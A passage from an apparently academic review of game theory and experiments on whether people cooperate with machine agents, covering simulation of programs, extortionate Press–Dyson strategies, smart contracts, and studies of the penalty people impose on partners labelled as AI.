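Cheaper checks make the retailer cheat less often without making her check more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for games of this type. The arrangement breaks down when a check costs more than 11.25 points. The retailer would then have to cheat more than 75% of the time to make checking worthwhile, and at that point she would ship short without checking.

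Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. This condition holds when the agent moves second. It fails in the one-round game with simultaneous moves, where the retailer has just as much reason to distrust the sales manager, because she would take advantage of an agent that she knew would cooperate.

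Simulation can also do harm. In one of their examples, two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, but the second must protect the profits with a password. If the first can cheaply simulate the second, she can learn the password and steal the money, so the second refuses to start the business. Similarly, a purchasing agent's code might reveal the highest price the retailer would pay.

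Being able to read the other player's choice can even hurt the reader. In another example, the reader normally gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Once the other player knows that the reader can see its choice, it can commit to a different action, and the reader's best response then gives her 1 and the other player 2. Some games work best when simulation takes some resources, but not too many, because one side needs protection from cheating and the other needs protection from constant inspection.

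These results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the agent can't distinguish it from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Commitment may keep more of its value when the reader can choose how precise an observation to buy. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second player pays for a more or less precise signal.

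### Readable rules that extort

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do, even if its program chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal only the program's probabilities. A retailer could then publish a program that openly cheats some of the time.

Suppose the agent moves second, always contests the invoice after a short delivery, and pays promptly only 30% of the time after a full one. The sales manager averages 33 points by shipping the full order and 30 by shipping short, so she still does best to cooperate. The retailer averages 106.5. Even though she can read and verify every line of the program, the retailer gets nearly all the benefit of her cooperation.

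Extortion is also possible in repeated games, even if both sides move at once. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of rules that depend only on the last round and fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. In a game that goes on indefinitely, the rule below makes the machine's average score exceed 30 points by three times as much as the person's does.

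| What happened in the last round | Chance that the machine cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 68% (13/19) |
| Only the person cooperated | 47% (9/19) |
| Only the machine cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, but there is a simpler way to see why it works.

1. After each round, take the machine's points above 30 and subtract three times the person's points above 30. If both cooperated, this gives 45 − 3 × 45 = −90. If only the person cooperated, it gives 90 + 3 × 15 = 135.
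2. Divide the result by 285. The rule changes the machine's chance of cooperating by this amount, starting from 1 if it just cooperated and from 0 if it just defected. After mutual cooperation, the chance is 1 − 90/285, or 13/19.
3. Over a long game, the rises and falls must cancel out, because the chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1.
4. The quantities in step 1 must therefore average zero, so the machine's average gain is three times the person's.

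Against this rule, a person who always defects gets 30 points a round. One who always cooperates gets 51, while the machine cooperates 60% of the time and gets 93. The two gains always move together, so she can't reduce the machine's score without reducing her own. The factor of three is arbitrary. A factor of one can give tit-for-tat, which is fair, and with very large factors the person's best score approaches 30 and the machine's approaches 108.75. Press and Dyson show that remembering more of the game gives her no advantage against such a rule.

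The sales manager can still refuse the retailer's rule. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If she thinks the retailer might relent, it can make sense for her to defect for a while and hold out for a fairer rule. But if the retailer has fixed the rule and, in Press and Dyson's words, "gone to lunch", resisting only lowers her score. Proof that a program cannot change protects her from one kind of cheating but also takes away her bargaining power.

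People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that an extortionate program earned more than a generous one only when people knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds.

### Making the person's side conditional

The sales manager would be in a stronger position if she too could make a binding conditional commitment. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose a way to do this that does not require her to be a program. A smart contract is code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, and nobody can change it once it is in place.

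Each player chooses a reaction function, which specifies what she will do for each action the other might take. The prisoner's dilemma has only four of these: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as the other player, or do the opposite. They are therefore much easier to understand than programs that respond to other programs. Each player puts her reaction function into a contract along with a deposit. A coordinating contract then looks for a pair of actions consistent with both reaction functions, carries it out with the deposited money, and returns the rest.

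If both players commit to matching the other's choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, an ambiguity that Kalai and colleagues noticed. Gudmundsson and Hougaard resolve it by assuming that players settle on the outcome both prefer, so a working contract would need an instruction to choose cooperation. Under that assumption, mutual matching is the only pair of reaction functions that supports mutual cooperation in equilibrium. Matching is also safe, because a player who commits to it can't get less than 30 points, while one who commits to always cooperating could get 15.

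These contracts leave less room for lopsided deals than the devices of Kalai and colleagues because they can't randomize who gets exploited. But Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that with four or more players, every outcome is an equilibrium of some set of reaction functions. For groups that pay into a shared project, they recommend that each member match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If one member then commits to paying nothing, everyone's contribution falls to zero, so nobody can free-ride.

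Smart contracts suit investments best, because the contract itself can hold and transfer the money. Deliveries are harder because the contract can release the retailer's payment but can't check what was delivered, so both sides must trust whoever reports that the order was complete.

A person's intentions may also be partly visible without any contract. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) suggests that people cooperate in single rounds with strangers because they expect their intentions to show. Someone who plans to cheat may show guilt, and the other player may notice and defect too. Capraro and Halpern argue that people carry this expectation over from everyday life, even into anonymous computer experiments where nobody can see them.

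Suppose the sales manager is sure that her partner will cooperate unless it detects that she plans to defect, in which case it will defect too. With the same payoffs, she should cooperate if she thinks the chance of detection is at least 50%. If she thinks her partner has only a 50% chance of cooperating even when it detects no such plan, the chance of detection must be at least 67%. If she thinks that chance of cooperating is less than 25%, even certain detection would not make cooperation worthwhile.

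In this theory, a supplier's choice depends on whether she believes her partner can detect her plans. She may doubt that a purchasing agent that exchanges only text messages can notice guilt, which would give her one more reason to cooperate less with a machine than with a person. But an agent with access to her past dealings might predict her behaviour better than a human buyer could. A retailer could then publish the rule "cooperate unless the system predicts a short delivery", along with the system's accuracy. Among readable rules, only this one could make cooperation worthwhile in a single round with simultaneous moves. Mistaken accusations would weaken the incentive, though. If the system wrongly flagged 30% of honest suppliers, it would have to catch at least 70% of dishonest ones for cooperation to remain worthwhile.

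## Experiments that reveal only that the partner is a machine

In most experiments on cooperation with machines, people learn that their partner is a machine but not how it makes decisions. These experiments measure how much this disclosure reduces cooperation, and some also measure how much of the reduction comes from doubt about the machine and how much from willingness to exploit it.

### Fifty rounds with a bot

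Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 people in the United States and Canada play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds. They falsely told 180 of the 350 people who played with another person that their partner was a bot, and 160 of the 348 who played with a bot that their partner was human. This let them separate how well the bots played from how people reacted to being told their partner was a bot.

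The bots ran S++, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour to the payoffs it receives. The researchers chose it because it beat other algorithms in simulations and needed only a few rounds to learn something useful. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", a target for its payoff, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation. It sticks with its current strategy while its payoffs meet the target and tries others when they fall short. The target drops when partners defect, and a bot with a lower target is less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, citing *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), explain that S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Its policy would be much harder to publish than tit-for-tat, because its next move depends on everything it has learned so far.

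Averaged across the labels, participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did better mostly because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, or roughly five moves in 50. A bot that was disclosed as a bot therefore did worse than a real human until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen.

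The label had no significant effect in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done before. This looks like weak reciprocity, with people less willing to return a bot's cooperation or forgive its defections. If they had simply doubted that a bot would cooperate, the effect should have been clearest in the first round, when they had only the label to go on. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they expected, so the data can't rule out such doubts.

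Disclosure also changed how the bots played. People defected more against bots they knew were bots, so the aspiration levels of those bots fell further than those of bots that passed as human. Part of the ten-point loss may therefore have come from bots that stopped cooperating in response to defection.

As an honest remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 participants before the game that, according to data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved essentially like those who knew only that their partner was a bot. The advice was probably sound, since participants who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (correlation 0.58). But it didn't tell participants the bot's policy, which was that S++ rewards cooperation and punishes long runs of defection, and they couldn't check the claim about the data. The result is therefore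 only weak evidence against policy disclosure, which the researchers left for later experiments to test.

They also considered whether people might accept bots that hide what they are, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. A bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to the deception in advance, as a general policy. Karpus and colleagues warn that such a policy could backfire, because people who suspect any partner might be a machine could start to exploit humans more as well.

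### Where the penalty appears

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found a large penalty for being labelled as AI in a game that resembles a commercial negotiation. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The 2,234 participants played up to ten rounds with the same opponents. All of them were human, but their opponents' screens labelled some of them as AI, and no player knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human.

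Exclusion from deals accounted for 29% of this gap, and worse terms accounted for the other 71%. "AI" players took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for "human" players. When players with a human label faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". "AI" players got less even in deals that all three players accepted.

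Proposers may have cared less about a machine, or they may have expected a machine to settle for less. The experiment can't distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, an agent that publicly committed to rejecting any offer below four points might do better.

In contrast, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that the label had almost no effect. The researchers used a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. In each of ten rounds, four players received 100 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so each token returned only 0.375 tokens to each player, including the one who gave it. One of the four players was a bot, which the researchers labeled on screen as either human or AI.

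The 236 participants gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less under the AI label. A test that the researchers hadn't planned in advance ruled out an average effect of more than 5 tokens, or 5% of the endowment. About 19% of participants doubted that the group was as described, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label made no difference because players saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had given what. Some bots gave everything in every round, some matched the group's average and some gave nothing, but these differences had no significant effect on what people gave either. Players in such a group can barely see a bot's policy, so a label that hints at it has little chance of affecting what they give.

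Hidden moves can't be the whole explanation. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, ran a similar game for 20 rounds with nearly 2,000 people. Again all the players were human, but some were told that their three partners were machines. These participants gave 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round when they saw only the group's total, and still gave 1.5 to 5.8 tokens less when they saw each player's contribution. The gap disappeared when participants were told that only one or two of their partners were machines.

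People may treat a machine worse when they can do so without hurting a human. That would explain these results, though none of the experiments tested it directly. In bargaining, a player can offer less to the "AI" and more to the "human". In a mixed public goods group, she can't withhold tokens from the machine without also withholding them from the people. If all her partners are machines, she has no human to protect, and she again treats the machines worse. A sales manager who exchanges messages with a retailer's AI purchasing agent is in a similar position to this last player, unless she thinks about the people who own the retailer.

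Repeated play doesn't seem to remove the penalty. It lasted through all 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, and Godazgar and colleagues found little sign of change over ten rounds. This is evidence against the idea that the penalty arises mainly because people don't know the machine's policy, since the policy should become clearer as they see more of its moves. The machine's behaviour can matter, however. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found no penalty for agents that chatted with people before each round and played fairly, but still found one for agents that always cooperated.

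### What people expect and what they do

Karpus and colleagues recorded both what people chose and what they expected their partner to do, to separate doubt about the partner from willingness to exploit it. They recruited participants online in the United States, and each played a single round with either another person or an AI. The AI cooperated about as often as people did in the same role, and participants were told that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

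The researchers used four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma paid 70 points each for mutual cooperation and 30 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 100 and her partner got nothing.
- In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chose between 70 points each and taking 100 for herself while the first got nothing.
- Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects her partner to defect does better by cooperating.
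- In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns more by cooperating too, so she has nothing to gain by exploiting her partner.

The table shows the percentage of participants who expected cooperation and the percentage who cooperated.

| Game | Expected it from a human | Expected it from an AI | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
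| Trust, first player | 56 | 55 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust, second player | 79 | 83 | 75 | 34 |
| Chicken | 67 | 70 | 69 | 56 |
| Stag hunt | 78 | 79 | 86 | 80 |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners didn't differ significantly in any game. Their choices differed only where a player could profit from her partner's cooperation. The biggest gap was among second players in the trust game, where 75% returned a human's cooperation but only 34% returned an AI's. These players already knew that their partner had cooperated, so doubt about the partner's choice can't explain the gap.

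The stag hunt also rules out a wish to beat the machine as the main motive. Few participants defected, although defecting against a cooperative machine would have left the machine with nothing while earning the participant 50 fewer points than cooperating.

A first player who cooperates in the trust game may be hoping for 70 points, so cooperating is not especially kind. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game, in which the partner took a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The participant then chose between an equal split and keeping everything. Participants chose the equal split 43% of the time with a human partner and 22% of the time with an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI. Only about 50 people in each group reached this choice, so the percentages are rough, but they are consistent with the trust game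 results.

People expected about as much cooperation from machines as from humans, but felt less obligation toward the machines. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as reciprocity with unequal obligations. It differs from the ordinary bias against outsiders found in earlier research, where people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them.

This exploitation of AI is also not universal. Karpus and colleagues later translated the instructions into Japanese and repeated the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game with 600 people in Japan. They had predicted that these participants would exploit AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Second players in the trust game cooperated 66% of the time with a human and 56% with an AI. That difference was not statistically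 significant, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

Japanese participants also reported more guilt than Americans after taking advantage of a cooperative AI, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers mention the idea that animism and Buddhism make Japanese people more accepting of robots, but also cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. Whatever the cause, a company that publishes a cooperative rule for its agent may take a greater risk in one country than in another.

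### How much of the penalty is doubt

The prisoner's dilemma data from the United States allow a rough estimate of how much it could help to give people better information. The table divides participants by what they expected.

| Partner | Expected cooperation | Of these, cooperated | Expected defection | Of these, cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 59 | 42 (71%) | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| AI | 52 | 28 (54%) | 49 | 8 (16%) |

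Overall cooperation was 13.4 percentage points lower with AI partners. This gap came mainly from people who expected their partner to cooperate. People who expected defection almost always defected, whoever their partner was.

If people had been as optimistic about AI as they were about humans, but had otherwise behaved the same, cooperation with AI would have risen by 2.8 points. If their expectations of AI had also influenced their cooperation as strongly as their expectations of humans did, the extra optimism would have added 4.1 points. Lower expectations of AI therefore explain about 20% to 30% of the penalty. This estimate is uncertain because the difference in expectations was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the true share could be zero or considerably higher.

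Disclosing a verified rule could make people certain that the machine will cooperate, not merely as optimistic about it as they are about humans. Disclosure could eliminate the penalty if this certainty led everyone to behave like the people who already expected cooperation. In that case, 54% would have cooperated with the AI, more than the 49% who cooperated with a human whose choice they didn't know.

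The trust game suggests that this is too optimistic. Its second player gets 70 points for cooperating and 100 for defecting, which is the same choice that a player in the prisoner's dilemma faces if she knows her partner has cooperated. Comparing the two games therefore gives a rough idea of how being certain of a partner's cooperation affects a player's own choice.

| | Cooperated without knowing the partner's choice | Cooperated after learning that the partner had |
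|---|---|---|
| United States, human partner | 49% | 75% |
| United States, AI partner | 36% | 34% |
| Japan, human partner | 41% | 66% |
| Japan, AI partner | 42% | 56% |

Americans cooperated much more with humans under certainty but no more with AI, so the penalty for AI partners grew from 13 points to 41. Japanese participants cooperated more under certainty with both humans and AI. Different people played the two games, and handing someone a decision may earn more goodwill than choosing at the same moment. But that difference between the games applied to both human and AI partners.

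The 54% figure was probably misleading because people who expect cooperation are often more cooperative themselves. Convincing a sceptic that the machine will cooperate doesn't make her a more cooperative person. If a machine cooperates whatever people do, verified disclosure of its policy might therefore recover little or no cooperation in the United States, at least in a single round.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

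People may feel free to cheat a machine because they think nobody loses by it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews 160 experiments and finds that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. It then tests how much this information matters.

Some of their American participants decided how to divide money with a passive partner, so they had no reason to worry about what the partner would do. Others made the same kind of choice after their partner had made a move that helped or hurt them. The table shows how often people chose the more generous of two options, with both games combined.

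| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Learning that a human would receive the money closed about 60% of the gap between a human partner and a machine that people had no information about. The researchers estimated that people who were already ahead would give up about 53p of their own money to raise a human partner's earnings by £1. They would give up about 31p if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a human, but almost nothing if no human received the money. Reciprocity followed a similar pattern and disappeared when no human benefited.

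Participants without information tended to believe whatever made selfishness easier to justify. About 42% thought nobody would receive the machine's earnings. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to people who had no decision to make, only 18% thought so.

These results suggest that some of the machine penalty comes from how researchers set up their experiments. In business, though, someone usually receives a machine's earnings. A retailer could tell suppliers who loses money when they ship less than it ordered. This information is separate from identity and policy disclosure, and would be easy to add to either.

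Other experiments are less encouraging. In a repeat of the trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. Godazgar and colleagues described the "AI" players to some groups as independent agents and to others as delegates acting for a human. The gap was about 16p per round with independent agents and 15p with delegates, although the data are consistent with a modest benefit from mentioning the human. People may need to be told explicitly that a person gets the money, or this information may help more when they are giving money away than when they are bargaining for it.

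### Testing a machine's limits

Someone who doesn't know a machine's rule can try to discover it by defecting and seeing what happens. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *When Trust Collides*, a study in which 30 young adults in China each played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three partners. GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, made the decisions for all three, but the study presented them as a human, an AI that followed rules written by programmers, and a large language model.

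Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and about 48% with each AI. In interviews, they said they defected early against the rule-based AI to find out how it punished defection. One participant thought they could identify its pattern and plan around it. Participants were more careful with the language model because they feared it might remember them as betrayers. The researchers had described the rule-based AI as predictable but withheld its rules, which gave participants a reason to try to work them out.

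The sample is small, and the overall gap came mainly from the men. The 15 women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based AI than with the language model. But the interviews suggest that people who can read an agent's rule don't need to defect to discover it, a benefit of policy disclosure that has little to do with trust. This matters most for an agent that plays grim trigger, because a single test defection would end cooperation for good.

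Makovi and colleagues found similar testing in their public goods game. Some groups could pay to reward or punish individual players after each round. The table shows how much less people gave when they thought all their partners were machines.

| What players could do after seeing each contribution | Machine penalty, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
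| Punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but neither closed the gap alone. When players could use both, the researchers found no clear evidence of a gap. Compared with having only one, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens but did not raise contributions in groups that knew they were all human.

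Makovi and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because people were testing whether they could give machines less and still earn the same rewards. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, but they kept their contributions steady with supposed humans. When punishment was also possible, they stopped testing the machines. Makovi and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern.

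Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so most of the effect seems to have come from the possibility of punishment. This is encouraging for conditional policies such as tit-for-tat, under which a player who defects can also expect a response. But the players in these groups knew only that their partners could punish them, and had no rule for predicting when they would.

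## Experiments in which people are told the machine's rule

In Makovi and colleagues' groups, people had to guess what would make a supposed machine punish them. A few other experiments told people the machine's rule or gave them a hint about it. These come closest to testing whether disclosing a machine's policy restores cooperation. But only two of those below also included people who played with a machine without learning anything about its rule, and both are small.

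### Agents that explain their strategy

*Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork* (Tulli, Correia and colleagues, 2019) used a computer game in which one person and two software agents form a band and try to release five albums. In each of the four rounds after the first, each player either cooperates by improving their instrument, which helps the band's next album succeed, or defects by improving their marketing, which raises only their own profit from a successful album.

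Some agents always cooperated, some cooperated only after a failed album, and some played tit-for-tat. In one condition the agents explained their strategy in speech bubbles, for example "My strategy is to always improve the instrument." In the other they announced only their move for that round.

| Agents' strategy | Average defections, out of 4 | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
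|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.11 | 5.98 | 4.90 |
| Cooperate only after a failed album | 1.70 | 3.81 | 4.89 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.06 | 4.95 | 5.51 |

The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people defected (p = 0.573), and there was no sign that the effect depended on the agents' strategy. People did not cooperate noticeably more when told that the agents would match their cooperation, or noticeably exploit agents they were told would always cooperate.

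Participants' trust, rated on a seven-point scale, rose when tit-for-tat and selfish agents explained themselves and fell when unconditional cooperators did. These changes differed significantly between strategies (p = 0.026), though none of the three was significant alone. With explanations, people trusted the selfish agents as much as the ones that always cooperated. Tulli and colleagues suspect that unconditional cooperation, once stated, looked like a poor strategy that no human would choose, but they found it puzzling that explaining it also made people identify less with the group. A company that judged its disclosures by asking customers how much they trust its agent could be misled, since trust changed here without an apparent change in behaviour.

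The experiment by Tulli and colleagues provides only weak evidence. They recruited 120 people online and dropped those who didn't finish, misreported their score or misunderstood the game, which left 52 people with explanations and 28 without. They collected data for the two conditions separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The published statistics imply that only six people without explanations played with unconditional cooperators. The statistics also don't account for 13 of the people with explanations, and the form of the tests suggests that these people faced a fourth strategy that the paper doesn't describe.

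A rough calculation from the reported spread of the data suggests that the experiment had about an even chance of missing a ten-point change in cooperation, the size of the whole machine penalty in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment. People defected in only about a third of their choices, and everyone received $4, apparently regardless of how they played. An agent that announces its move every round also reveals a good deal about its rule anyway, especially if the rule is to cooperate every time.

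### A hint about a copying program

The other comparison is much older and used real money. Pool and Grofman's undated manuscript, *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, describes an experiment with 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21. Each played three 100-round games against what they knew was a computer.

The program played a partial version of tit-for-tat. In some games it copied the person's last move seven times out of eight and otherwise did the opposite. In other games it copied only five times out of eight. The person won 5 pfennigs if both cooperated, nothing if both defected, and 8 by defecting alone, but lost 3 by cooperating alone. When the program copied seven times out of eight, steady cooperation therefore earned an average of 4 pfennigs a round, compared with 1 for steady defection. When it copied five times out of eight, cooperation earned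 2 and defection 3.

Some players received a message from a "spy in the computer room". It said that the computer kept to one strategy throughout a game, and that this strategy might depend on the player's earlier moves. The message didn't fully disclose the policy, since it didn't say how the computer would respond to any particular move. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first two games. Every player switched from one program to the other between those games.

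| | First game, copies 5 in 8 | First game, copies 7 in 8 | Second game, copies 5 in 8 | Second game, copies 7 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint (27 people) | 32% | 37% | 17% | 45% |
| Hint (14 people) | 30% | 55% | 47% | 51% |

In the first game, the hint seems to have worked as a designer would hope. People who received it cooperated 19 points more than those who didn't where cooperation was profitable, and about as much where it wasn't. In the second game, people without the hint noticed that cooperation had stopped being profitable and mostly gave it up. Pool and Grofman had expected the hint to help people earn more, but those who had it kept cooperating almost half the time, which reduced their earnings.

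Some participants who received the hint may have concluded in the first game that the computer rewarded cooperation, and then stopped checking. If so, partial information about a rule can lead people to keep cooperating after the rule has stopped rewarding it. A retailer that advertised a responsive agent and later made it less responsive might profit from this for a while. But the two groups with the hint had only eight and six people, and the main tests of its effect did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results justify a larger experiment in which people are told the full rule.

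### Playing against a known grim trigger

Duffy and colleagues told participants the complete rule. Participants played 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that followed grim trigger, with the payoffs used in the supplier example. The instructions explained the rule in plain words and said it involved no randomness. Before starting, participants had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the rule and the chance that a game would continue. During play, the screen also showed what the computer would do in the current round.

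Telling participants the machine's rule should have removed any doubt about its policy. They then faced an individual choice with one correct answer, which was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. The first two samples were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers in the United States. They faced six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7, four times each.

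Duffy and colleagues used Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data from experiments between humans to estimate how often people would cooperate at the same values of δ when they don't know their partner's policy.

| Partner | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Known grim trigger program, students | 10% | 76% |
| Known grim trigger program, online workers | 26% | 74% |
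| Human, inexperienced players (estimate) | 46% | 56% |
| Human, after 25 games (estimate) | 16% | 63% |

People who knew the rule responded more strongly to δ, at least among the students. When cooperation was profitable, they cooperated about 13 points more than experienced players facing humans, and when it wasn't, they cooperated far less than inexperienced players. A company that discloses a conditional rule may therefore lose some cooperation in short relationships, because customers who would have cooperated out of habit or decency can see that defecting is profitable.

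This comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure, however, because no group in the experiment played against the same program without knowing its rule. The human experiments differ in both the partner's identity and what players knew, so the comparison combines any machine penalty with any benefit of disclosure. If the penalty lowered cooperation, then disclosure raised it by more than 13 points at δ = 0.7.

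Duffy and colleagues also used no values of δ between 0.4 and 0.67, although knowing the rule should matter most just above 0.5. At δ = 0.67, a calculating player would cooperate if she thought there was even a 25% chance of facing grim trigger. An experiment at δ = 0.55 that compared a group that knows the rule with one that knows only that it faces a machine would be a much better test.

### Mistakes against a known rule

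Even with the rule in front of them, only 2 of the 100 students and 1 of the 149 online workers made the best choice in every round of every game. Because referees doubted that these results were robust, Duffy and colleagues tested another 101 students in person in 2025, using values of δ up to 0.85, which made the games longer. Three of these students played perfectly.

The students' mistakes often lost them few points. The first group of students averaged 3,835 points over all their games, about 95% of what perfect play would have earned. In the longer games the average fell to 84%, and 86% of the students would have earned more in those games by skipping the arithmetic and cooperating in every round.

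Many students chose the less profitable first move, even though they knew the machine's rule for certain. At δ = 0.4, about half of them cooperated, although cooperating throughout is worth 125 points and defecting 140. At δ = 0.85, 22% opened with defection, although cooperation is worth 500 points and defection 290.

People made two other kinds of mistake in later rounds. One was to return to cooperation after having defected. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so each attempt earned 15 points instead of 30 and brought no later benefit. About 52% of the first students, 54% of the online workers and 60% of the later students did this at least once. (The paper's introduction gives 40% for the last group, but its detailed results show that 40% is the share who never did it.) These attempts made up only 6% to 11% of the choices in games that lasted beyond one round, and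 they became rarer with practice. But between a quarter and a third of the people in each sample made them in at least three separate games.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that some of these players may have wanted to check that the computer really did what the screen said. That would be an informal kind of policy verification, and each try lost only 15 points. But it can't explain why some people kept trying in game after game. They may have been following a habit from dealing with other people, where a cooperative move after a betrayal can work as an apology.

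The other mistake was to cooperate for a while and then defect, hoping to do so in the last round. Between 69% and 78% of each sample tried this. Since δ never changes within a game, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round ten as in round one, so anyone who was right to cooperate at the start should keep cooperating. One student in the longer games cooperated for four rounds at δ = 0.8 and then defected. The game lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 720 points instead of the 1,125 that cooperating throughout would have earned.

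Unlike the first mistake, this one became more common as people gained experience. A few of them profited from it by luck in the short games. If a retailer published that its agent plays grim trigger, suppliers could ship full orders for months and then try a short one, after which the agent would contest every invoice permanently. Tit-for-tat would suit such people better when δ is high enough to sustain it, because returning to cooperation after a defection is then the right choice. The researchers avoided tit-for-tat because this would have made mistakes harder to identify.

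### Known machines among unknown people

People often deal with a machine whose rule they know and with other people whose plans they don't. Duffy and Xie (2016) studied this in 12-player communities of humans and robots. In every round, a computer shuffled the community into groups of two, three or six to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, there was a 0.75 chance of another.

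The instructions described exactly how the robots played. Each robot cooperated until anyone in one of its groups defected, and from then on it always defected. A single defection could therefore spread through the community and eventually come back to the person who started it. This happens fast in groups of six but takes longer in pairs, because the defector keeps meeting robots that are still cooperating. The instructions did not specify how long it would take, so people had to judge that themselves.

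The table gives the human players' cooperation rates. Temptation is the extra payoff from defecting, as a share of what each player gets when everyone cooperates.

| Humans among the 12 players | Group size | Temptation | Can the robots' rule sustain cooperation? | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50% | Yes | 80% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% | Yes | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | Yes | 69% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% | No | 44% |
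| 1 | 2 | 50% | No | 36% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | Yes | 42% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | Yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

People who played only with the robots responded sensibly to a fairly complicated rule. In the first condition listed, their cooperation rose from 73% in the first half of the session to 87% in the second, as they saw how quickly defecting led the robots to defect against them. Duffy and Xie conclude that people can work out the consequences of such a rule, and that cooperation among humans fails because people are unsure what the others will do.

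This result seems more encouraging than that of the later experiment with grim trigger, but the two are compatible. Average behavior can follow incentives closely even if almost every individual makes mistakes. Here too, a fifth of the choices were uncooperative in the conditions where people did best.

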